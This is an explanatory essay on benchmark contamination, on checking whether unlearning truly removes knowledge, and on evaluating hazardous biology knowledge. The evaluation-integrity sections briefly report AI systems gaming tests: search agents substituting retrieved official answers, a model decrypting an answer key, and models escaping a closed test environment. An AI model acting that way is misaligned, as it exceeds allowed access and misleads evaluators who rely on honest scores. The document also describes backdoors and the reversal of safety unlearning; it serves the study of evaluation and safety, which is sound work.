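Suppose a quiz about 100 bridges includes the question "In what year did the Dunmarrow Bridge open?" If the quiz measures knowledge of bridges, a model that learned the year from the newspaper article deserves the point. A model that trained on the quiz's answer sheet also knows the year, but its score is misleading. The quiz is useful only as a sample of what a model knows about bridges in general, and this model may know few bridges beyond those 100.

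For a test of search skill, even exposure to the article is a problem, because a model that already knows the year doesn't need to search. The high closed-book scores in *LiveBrowseComp* therefore matter for search benchmarks, though they wouldn't for a trivia quiz. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) similarly treat prior access to information as contamination only when it lets a model reach a score by some means other than the ability the score is meant to measure.

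This is a good definition, but it can be hard to apply. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Django, a web framework, whose hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might know that too, and using that knowledge would be legitimate in most programming work. But this task is to make the change that led to version 4.1, so knowing what that version contains is very close to knowing the answer.

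### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a problem description and the code from before the fix. The model changes the code, and tests it can't see determine whether the change is correct. Because the projects are public, the problems and fixes could easily be in a model's training data.

OpenAI looked for evidence of this in February 2026 by having GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the chat version of GPT-5.2. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, the description, the human-written fix and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to get each model to recall details. It could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, quoted a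 comment from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word.

Access to the solutions helped GPT-5 ask precise questions, but it also meant GPT-5 could reveal them. The audit tested training exposure, and everything GPT-5 wrote became context for the model it was questioning. If GPT-5 revealed part of a fix in a question, the other model could repeat it or work out the rest, and the reply would look like a memory from training. Similarly, asking a model about "the bridge that opened two years before 1936" can't show whether it trained on the Dunmarrow Bridge article. For each apparent case of strong contamination, OpenAI therefore had another judge check that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much.

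How much unprompted detail suggests that a model saw the answer in training is a matter of degree. In one published example, GPT-5 told GPT-5.2 that something "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 replied with the fix, which makes the code stop early if either the username or the password is missing. A good programmer could guess part of that from the hint, but GPT-5.2 also got the password check and the function name right, and the hint mentioned neither.

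The Gemini example is stronger evidence. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash described the bug, which allowed usernames to end with a line break, and wrote out the corrected code. This doesn't prove that the model trained on the benchmark, because SWE-bench IDs include the number under which the fix was submitted, and the model could have learned the same details from Django's public development history.

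OpenAI published examples of contamination but no rate. Chen and colleagues estimated one by having human experts question the models. The experts started with the task ID and a small part of the description, revealed more in stages, and checked the model's answers for details they hadn't yet supplied. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage in more than 65 percent of tasks. In more than 18 percent, the model recalled parts of the actual fix or tests. The lower figure is the safer estimate of contamination, because a capable model can often work out the general idea of a fix from the description.

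A good control for any such interview would be to ask about an invented task with an invented fix. If a model also "recalled" that fix, it must have inferred the fix from the questions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* largely avoids the problem by never asking about the text it looks for. The researchers gave base models, which have had only pretraining, a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark with the official answers, none of which were in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, with their reference solutions. One reproduced problem included the original's misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 percent.

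The researchers then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. This harsh correction cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 percent to 3.7 percent, although the model could surely solve many of those exercises without having seen them. The 16.6-point drop is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of the detected leaks, and it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

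### Flawed tests and the audit of SWE-bench Pro

In OpenAI's audit, experienced engineers also reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't ask for. In one case the tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution with any other name failed. The 59.4 percent isn't a contamination rate, because these flaws would exist even if no model had trained on the benchmark. It also doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because the engineers looked at ones that models often failed.

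Flawed tests lower the scores of models that solve the problem correctly, while contamination tends to raise scores. The two can interact when a test requires a name that appears only in the original fix, because a model trained on that fix has an advantage that programming skill can't replace. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

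OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later audited that benchmark too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4 percent) as broken, and a separate team of engineers identified 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of these flaws, not because it had found more contamination.

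The best model had meanwhile reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6 percent of the benchmark was sound, so that model must have passed some broken tasks. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix was enough. Others left out a requirement, which a model may have guessed or remembered from training, and the pass rate can't be used to tell which happened.

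### Finding the answers during a test

A model with web access can find a test's answers even if its training data contained none of them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, first described this problem and called it search-time contamination. They tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on tests including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. For about 3 percent of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent calculated a wrong answer, compared it with the official answer and chose the latter.

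The questions with retrieved copies might have been easier than the rest. The researchers therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent. A drop of that size on 3 percent of the questions would change the overall HLE score by half a point at most. The true effect could be larger, because the researchers searched only for web addresses of copies on one site.

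*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what the agents found and distinguishes three levels of leakage. In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include links to likely sources of test material, such as a dataset or an exam-preparation site. In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the question's wording or the passage it is based on, but no answer. In explicit answer leakage, the agent retrieves both the question and the answer.

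They ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks: MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA, Medbullets, and the medical questions in MMLU and HLE. All six showed some contamination. MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams, was the worst, with answers retrieved for almost a quarter of the questions. The agent's accuracy on MedMCQA varied with what it had found:

| What the agent retrieved | Questions | Accuracy |
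|---|---|---|
| No suspicious links | 533 | 90.2% |
| Suspicious links only | 934 | 84.4% |
| Links and question context | 115 | 61.7% |
| Links and the answer | 324 | 97.5% |
| Links, question context and the answer | 183 | 90.2% |

Wang and colleagues assume that the questions in these groups are equally hard, which seems unlikely. Finding the text of a question shouldn't lower accuracy to 61.7 percent. More likely, the agent searches longer on hard questions and so finds more copies of them. If so, the gap between 97.5 and 90.2 percent may understate how much the retrieved answers helped.

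The same assumption affects the paper's main result, that contamination inflated performance by up to 4 percent. This figure is for 149 HLE questions and appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all of them (24.8 percent) and on the 77 without suspicious links (20.8 percent). But the agent retrieved an answer for only three of the 149 questions, so retrieved answers can account for at most about 2 percentage points.

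A high leakage rate doesn't always inflate scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its accuracy was 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without. Anthropic reports a similar result for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. After finding 11 unintended solutions in one set of results, Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those problems, and the system still solved eight.

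Coding agents may find the answer in the material that comes with the task, without searching the web. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study of SWE-bench in which the problem description or its comments contained the solution for 32.67 percent of successful fixes. The project's version history can also include the human fix. Epoch AI turns off network access and deletes all history after the date of the original problem report in its own runs, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

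### Leaks from the future in forecasting tests

Researchers often test forecasting by backtesting, in which a model predicts past events as if they hadn't happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how both training and search can reveal those events' outcomes to the model.

Stated training cutoffs are approximate, so a model may have trained on reports of an event that happened after its stated cutoff. A search restricted to old pages may return a page that someone has since updated, or an old article with current headlines beside it. The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome. For example, a test written in 2025 might include only questions whose answers are already known. If one of them is whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

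El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured contamination during search on about 390 forecasting questions. They set the search engines to return only pages from before each question opened. Even so, at least one page contained major information from after that date for 71 percent of questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41 percent of questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo.

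To measure the effect of leaks, the researchers gave a model different sets of these pages for 93 questions about events after its training cutoff. They scored its forecasts by squared error, where lower is better and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with leak-free pages and about 0.11 with the most revealing ones. The training data couldn't have supplied these outcomes, so the improvement came from the context. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because the researchers chose questions for which a search had found the answer.

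Better filtering reduces leakage but may not eliminate it. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found that 1.37 percent still stated a fact from after the cutoff.

Leakage from training is harder to measure. Researchers often compare a model's forecasts for events before and after its cutoff, and *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that models with recent cutoffs can look artificially good on questions that overlap with their training period. But Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can't separate leaked outcomes from legitimate knowledge of recent events. They tested five models only on events after their cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in their training data. Four still did better on the earlier events. An auditor would normally take this as a sign of leakage, but the models probably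 did better because they knew more about the situation just before those events.

Zhang and Stadie also show why even a weak trace matters. Let h be the probability a model would honestly give, Y the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), and w the strength of the leak, from 0 to 1. In their simple model, the leak moves the forecast to:

P = (1 − w)h + wY

If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way toward the true outcome, the squared error is multiplied by (1 − w)². For example, if an event happened and the forecast without the leak was 40 percent, the squared error would be 0.36. A leak with w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 70 percent and cuts the error to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters.

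Measuring the leak requires a comparison. Zhang and Stadie suggest either looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff or comparing the model with a second one that didn't train on the outcomes but whose knowledge goes out of date in a similar way. The earlier comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 used the second method, so it is more convincing than a simple comparison of dates.

### What each remedy leaves open

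Most remedies work against only one of the two routes:

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Training on the questions | Training on their sources, and finding those sources during a search |
| Questions about events after the cutoff | Training on the questions or the facts behind them | Finding leaked answers during a search, and the training of later models |
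| Canary filtering | Training on labeled copies | Unlabeled copies in training, and all search leaks |
| Blocked sites | Finding answers on those sites | Copies on other sites, and everything in the weights |
| Inspection of search logs | Undetected use of retrieved answers | Everything in the weights, and leaks that the logs don't show |

Keeping the questions private only partly protects a benchmark from contamination. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical test based on published case reports. Even if nobody leaks the questions, a model that trained on the reports may recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. It may also have trained on so many similar questions that it recognizes the pattern. Testing a commercial model also sends the questions to its developer, so they stay private only if the developer doesn't train on them.

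Canary strings can label benchmark files as well as serve as a hidden test. Benchmark creators put the same unusual string in every file, and developers remove any document that contains it from their training data. This fails if someone copies the questions without the string. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from which third parties had removed the canary strings. Developers can also search for the questions themselves with n-gram overlap checks, but these miss most paraphrases and translations.

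Blocking sites works only against known copies. Encrypting the answers can also fail. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that a model identified the test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A closed test environment is a stronger barrier, but in July 2026 models escaped from one during a cybersecurity test. According to Angulo and colleagues, the developer had deliberately relaxed its safety settings, and accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key.

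Search logs can show that an agent opened a page with the answer, and running the question again without that page can show whether it affected the agent's answer. Automated checks of the logs miss some leaks. Wang and colleagues compared their automated check with human judgments on Medbullets and found that it caught 83.3 percent of answer leaks, with no false alarms. Many commercial agents provide only a summary and a list of links, which makes such checks harder. A log with no leaks doesn't rule out training exposure, because an agent can recall an answer and then cite a respectable page that supports it.

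Benchmark creators can't promise that future agents won't find the answers, since that depends on each run. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that whoever publishes a score should report which kinds of contamination they controlled for, and should be free to answer "unknown". Few do so now. Of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, only 5 percent fully described their controls against training on the questions. Of the 21 documents where a model could have found answers during the test, only one fully described its controls against that.

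## Checking whether unlearning has removed knowledge

Suppose a developer wants to undo a model's training on the Dunmarrow Bridge article. Retraining without the article would be expensive, and thousands of people might ask for similar removals. Unlearning instead changes the existing model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay.

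One common method trains the model in reverse on the forget set and normally on the retain set, by minimizing:

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + αL_retain(θ)

This makes the forgotten texts less probable, and α controls how strongly training protects everything else. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's activations in a random direction when it processes text from the forget set. Neither method shows what is left in the weights afterwards.

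### Three goals

People want at least three things from unlearning. The first is a model that matches one trained without the forget set. The second is a model whose weights no longer hold some body of knowledge, wherever it came from. The third is a model that doesn't produce certain outputs.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of the second goal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if the new weights share no information with it:

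I(U(θ); Y) = 0

If the bridge had opened in 1935 instead of 1934, and the article had said so, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

Retraining achieves the first goal but can fail at the other two. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model retrained without a certain phone number could still generate it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, a model retrained without the bridge article might learn "1934" from another newspaper. An output filter can block every mention of the bridge, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

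In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) show that unlearning can meet one of the goals without meeting another. They trained image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misclassify an image, and assumed the developer had found only 10 percent of the poisoned training images. Retraining without those images left the attack working 76 to 100 percent of the time, because the other 90 percent were still in the data. Editing one layer of the original model cut the success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent. But the trigger was still stored in earlier layers, and the attack returned after one to ten more training steps.

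### The verification problem

A test of unlearning has to reveal any remaining knowledge without supplying it. Asking the model when the bridge opened may miss some of that knowledge, because a model can fail to recall a fact it has stored. Showing it the article supplies the answer. Most disputes about unlearning concern tests that fall between these extremes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based only on a model's outputs can show that the data are gone. Someone could take a model that passes the test, add all the original model's internal features to its hidden layer, and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The outputs wouldn't change, but the model would now contain everything the original had extracted from the data.

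Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model with random initial weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. So matching the outputs had not removed whatever made Korean easy for the bilingual model to relearn.

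Testers often go beyond ordinary questions by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model or searching for unusual prompts that bring the answers back. Both approaches risk information injection, in which the test accidentally supplies the knowledge it is meant to detect.

### A model with nothing to remember

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests for information injection with a model that had nothing to unlearn. Phi-1.5, a small model, was released before TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, so it could not have trained on it. The researchers turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on other questions from the set rose significantly.

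If an unlearned model had improved in this way, a tester might well have concluded that it had kept the knowledge. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious correlations within the benchmark. They say the questions are about distinct people, but with ten questions per author, some authors may have appeared on both sides of the split. Phi-1.5 may also have become better at multiple-choice questions in general, or learned what the right answers in this set tend to look like. Whatever the cause, improvement after such training doesn't by itself show that a model had kept the knowledge it was meant to forget.

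### Could a prompt contain the answers?

Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to tests that use prompts. In an earlier study, researchers added a 100-token prefix, chosen by software, to questions from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. With the prefix, an unlearned model answered nearly 55 percent of about 1,300 questions correctly. Feng and colleagues ask whether the prefix itself could have supplied those answers.

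The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry about 15 bits. Each answer is one of four options, which takes 2 bits to specify:

Capacity of the prefix: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Answers recovered: 1,300 × 0.55 × log₂ 4 ≈ 1,430 bits

So the prefix had just enough room. The second figure is too high because it counts answers that the model could have guessed. A model that knew 40 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 55 percent, and storing the answers it knew would take only 1,040 bits. The theoretical minimum is even lower, about 380 bits, because a list that needs to be only 55 percent correct can have errors wherever they save space. Correcting the estimate strengthens the objection.

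But a prefix with room for 1,300 answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The software fitted the prefix to fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, so any information about the rest had to come from somewhere else. It could have come from the unlearned model, in which case the unlearning had failed. It could also have come from the original model, which was used in the fitting and could answer many of the questions, though a comparison on a handful of questions seems unlikely to transfer the answers to a thousand others. Or the questions may share patterns, so that a prefix fitted to a few of them helps with many.

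The estimate shows that injection was possible, but not that it happened. Most of the improvement seems more likely to have come from knowledge left in the unlearned model.

Feng and colleagues support their argument with a second experiment, in which they trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then used that copy and seven questions to fit a prefix. The prefix raised the original Llama's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. This time, the model used to fit the prefix had trained on the answers, so the prefix may encode some of them. But it may also have helped a small model use knowledge it already had, or choose answer letters better. Fitting another prefix with a copy that hadn't trained on the answers would help separate these explanations.

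The score also depends on the answer format. With a fitted prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9 percent when the testers compared its probabilities for the letters A to D, but only 26.3 percent when they checked the answers it wrote out. The prefix may therefore have improved the model's choice of letters more than its access to the facts. The lower score doesn't prove that the facts were gone, since writing out an answer is harder than recognizing it.

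Feng and colleagues recommend that testers report how much information a test could supply to the model and try several answer formats. For exact wording, the compression ratio already limits how much the prompt can supply, because it counts only prompts that are shorter than the text they produce.

### Relearning from unrelated facts

In 2024, Deeb and Roger tried to avoid information injection by using facts that can't be inferred from one another. Knowing one stranger's birthday, for example, doesn't help you guess another's. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the facts are independent, the retraining can't teach the model the missing answers and can only undo whatever stops it from giving them.

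They measured the result as a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, such as the years of major events, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with each of the three unlearning methods compared. Guessing could explain a rate that high only if the original model did barely better than guessing.

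They also had a control, though only for invented birthdays. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent after training on the other four fifths, not much better than guessing among four options. They then fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and made it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent. Since the original model can't have scored above 100 percent, the unlearned models' scores must also have been below 35 percent, close to the control. These methods may really have removed the birthdays, or they may have hidden them from the test. Benchmarks like TOFU also add their facts by fine-tuning, so success on them may be little evidence that a method removes knowledge from pretraining.

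A tiny amount of training can reverse unlearning. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which unlearning with RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP-Bio from 64.4 percent to 29.9 percent. Fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set raised it back to 62.4 percent. Five samples of other material are very unlikely to have supplied hundreds of biology answers, so this is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the model.

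### What makes relearning work

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that training on sentences with a similar structure revives forgotten facts more effectively than training on a related topic. They made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors, including Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and tested whether further training let it name each author again from a description such as a date and place of birth. Training on questions that asked for other authors' names in the same format restored the forgotten names more effectively than training on other facts about the forgotten authors.

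This result is harder to dismiss as information injection than a gain on a multiple-choice test would be, because the model had to produce the full name exactly and the training data that worked best concerned entirely different people. The less effective data did contain forgotten names, in questions such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The reversal curse may explain why these questions helped so little, since they trained the model to give a birthplace from a name, while the test required a name from a birthplace.

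In a separate test on Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless filler text revived answers about as well as text about the books. The researchers measured recovery by how much the wording overlapped with the original model's answers, so some of the increase may have come only from the model writing normal sentences again.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why unlearning is easily reversed. Most of the variation in a model's activations lies along a few directions that many texts share. Unlearning mainly changes the model along those directions, and training on other texts easily reverses the changes, often by more than 90 percent. Their method therefore targets the less prominent directions. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the original model scored 57.6 percent. After unlearning and retraining on related facts,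 a model treated with RMU scored 54.6 percent, while the best combination that included the new method scored 31.6 percent. This is a large improvement in resistance to one kind of retraining, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

Not all unrelated training brings knowledge back. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on samples irrelevant to the forget set failed to restore the forgotten knowledge, although training on hazardous biology could revive knowledge of cybersecurity and vice versa. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) also found that recovery was slower with unrelated data than with the forget set. In their main test of a single unlearning request, they retrained the model on the entire forget set, and accuracy often returned almost to its original level. But the model could have relearned the material from that retraining,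 so the final accuracy alone can't show how much knowledge had survived unlearning.

### What would count as proof

The best evidence of retained knowledge comes from giving the same test to a model that never had the knowledge. What matters is the difference:

Excess recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model after the test procedure − accuracy of the never-exposed model after the same procedure

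Suppose a tester invents 100 bridges with random opening years and trains one model on all of them. A second model gets the same training without the bridges. The tester makes the first model unlearn the bridges, trains both models on 80 of the bridges, and asks about the other 20. If the unlearned model gives 15 correct years and the second model gives one, the unlearned model almost certainly kept some of the knowledge. If each model gives one correct year, the unlearning may have worked, or the test may have been too weak.

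*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows how badly a tester could be misled without this comparison. It tested image classifiers that had been retrained without one of ten classes and scored 0 percent on it. After a relearning procedure, they scored between 12.2 and 54.1 percent on the missing class. They had never trained on that class, so the scores can't be traces of forgotten training. Relearning speed is a useful second measure, as in the Korean experiment, because any capable model will eventually learn the material with enough training.

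A control is also needed when knowledge does not return. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models recovered little because their general behavior had already collapsed. The main alternative explanations, and the checks for them, are:

| Result | Alternative explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers return after fine-tuning | The fine-tuning supplied answers or clues | Fine-tune a never-exposed model in the same way |
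| Answers return with a special prompt | The prompt supplied information or helped with the format | Give a never-exposed model the same prompt, and vary the format |
| Answers don't return | The model is too damaged to answer anything well | Test it on the retain set and on new material |

There is usually no version of a large commercial model that was never exposed to the material, unless the developer has trained one on filtered data. Without one, testers have to rely on answers that are very hard to guess and that nothing in the test could have supplied. Questions that ask for a name or a random number are much better for this than multiple-choice questions.

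### Putting the knowledge back through the input

Even perfect removal wouldn't stop a model from using the knowledge when someone supplies it again. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this "ununlearning". In their example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger from a model but leaves its knowledge of cats, stripes and size, because the model needs this to reason about other animals. A user can then describe a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

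Unlearning changes only the weights, and the user's description is in the context. At best, unlearning makes a model behave as if it had never trained on tigers, and such a model could still use the description. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent certain uses also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how well models can rebuild complicated knowledge from a description. It also explicitly leaves privacy aside. Someone who pastes the bridge article into a chat and asks when the bridge opened should usually get a correct answer, even if the developer has removed the article from the weights.

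### When the model can't use what it is given

In practice, many unlearned models can't use the facts they were trained to forget, even when the prompt supplies them. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026, first released in October 2025) tested six unlearning methods on TOFU by asking about the forgotten authors with the relevant facts in the prompt. For Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, performance on this open-book test fell by 15.5 to 100 percent, depending on the method. Three methods, including RMU, reduced it almost to zero.

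In one example, the prompt described how Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti drew on his childhood in Kuwait City in his writing. Five of the six unlearned models failed to answer a question about this correctly. The RMU model repeated the syllable "den", and another invented a "Gulf-Fieber". The one method that succeeded trains the model toward different answers instead of penalizing the original ones. Overall, it best preserved the model's ability to answer from information in the prompt, but it was less effective at making the model forget.

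These results don't contradict Shumailov and colleagues, who were writing about ideal removal. A model that had never trained on the authors should have no special difficulty reading about them, so an unlearned model that fails only on forgotten topics differs from a retrained one. Something in its weights still responds to those topics, which suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

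After unlearning, a model could recognize an author's name and break down without holding any other information about him, so the breakdown doesn't show that the forgotten facts are still there. Unlearning could also have both erased a fact and damaged related abilities. If the model fails on unfamiliar passages too, the cause may just be general damage.

A tester could learn more by changing the answer in the supplied text. Suppose a model that has unlearned the bridge answers "1951" after reading an article with the year changed to 1951, but can't answer "1934" after reading the original. If this pattern held for many invented bridges with random years, the weights would have to contain information about the true years, because the models would be avoiding those years in particular. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the knowledge would not have been removed. If the model instead failed with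 both years, the tester would know only that it had trouble with the topic. A score far below 25 percent on a four-option test is also a bad sign, because a model needs some information about the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

RMU did very badly on the open-book test, and fine-tuning on five samples almost completely reversed its effect. These results come from different models and different material, but together they fit suppression of the knowledge much better than removal.

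But passing the open-book test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Peng and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the unlearned model for answering like the original one when the facts are in the prompt. With three unlearning methods, this raised the average open-book score from 0.54 to 0.98 for Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 for Qwen3-8B, where 1 is perfect. Scores without the facts in the prompt changed by only about 2 or 3 percentage points. The extra term teaches the model when to use the information but doesn't remove it from the weights.

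## Evaluating hazardous knowledge with and without reference material

Much of the research on unlearning aims to stop models from helping people make weapons. Evaluators usually give a model a closed-book test to find out whether it has dangerous knowledge, but many people use models that can search the web.

### What WMDP measures

The best-known public test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024). The published version of their paper, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Publishing questions about how to make weapons would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. A WMDP score therefore measures even dangerous knowledge only indirectly.

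Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They add that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the long series of steps an attack requires. The first claim assumes that the model can't get the knowledge elsewhere. A model with a search tool might fail the closed-book questions and then look up the answers.

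The score also depends on how well a model guesses. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25. They also showed three models the answer options without the questions and removed the 405 questions that all three still got right, leaving 868 of the original 1,273. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20.

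Question format also makes a large difference. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 79.2 percent of WMDP-Bio correctly when given answer options, but 42.7 percent when it had to write its own answers. Wrong answers can still be harmful. After unlearning with RMU, the model wrote correct answers to only 8.4 percent of the questions, yet 13.8 percent of its responses contained details that at least one of three judge models classified as actionable.

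### From test scores to laboratory work

Many models now score well on WMDP-Bio. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78 to 86 percent for four open models. But making a weapon takes practical skill, equipment and materials as well as facts, and a written test measures only some of these.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory performance in 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks such as growing cells, with no one to guide them. About half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models. In the group with models, 5.2 percent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

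Only nine people finished the series, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial shows that models can do well on biology tests and still give people little or no help in the laboratory. Today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, so this result may not apply to them.

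### *Deep Ignorance*

Filtering pretraining data is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter for biology that could be misused.

The researchers first had another model list key terms from 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP. Their stronger filter deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the main pretraining collection. For the last stage of training, a weaker filter used a classifier to review the flagged documents and keep those it judged harmless. This review used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

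The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP-Bio, they scored at about the level of chance when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers without showing the options together. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, but still worse than the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model was weak because the researchers had trained it only until it reached 50 percent on the original questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores almost as well, so the cleaned-up versions of the test are much more informative.

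The researchers then trained the filtered models on the same 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models' closed-book scores stayed low for more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text also didn't raise the scores, although such training can quickly undo safeguards added after a model is first trained. This is good evidence that the knowledge was missing rather than hidden. However, the researchers used one collection to build the filter, attack it and help test it, so the filter might be less effective against hazardous text that looks different.

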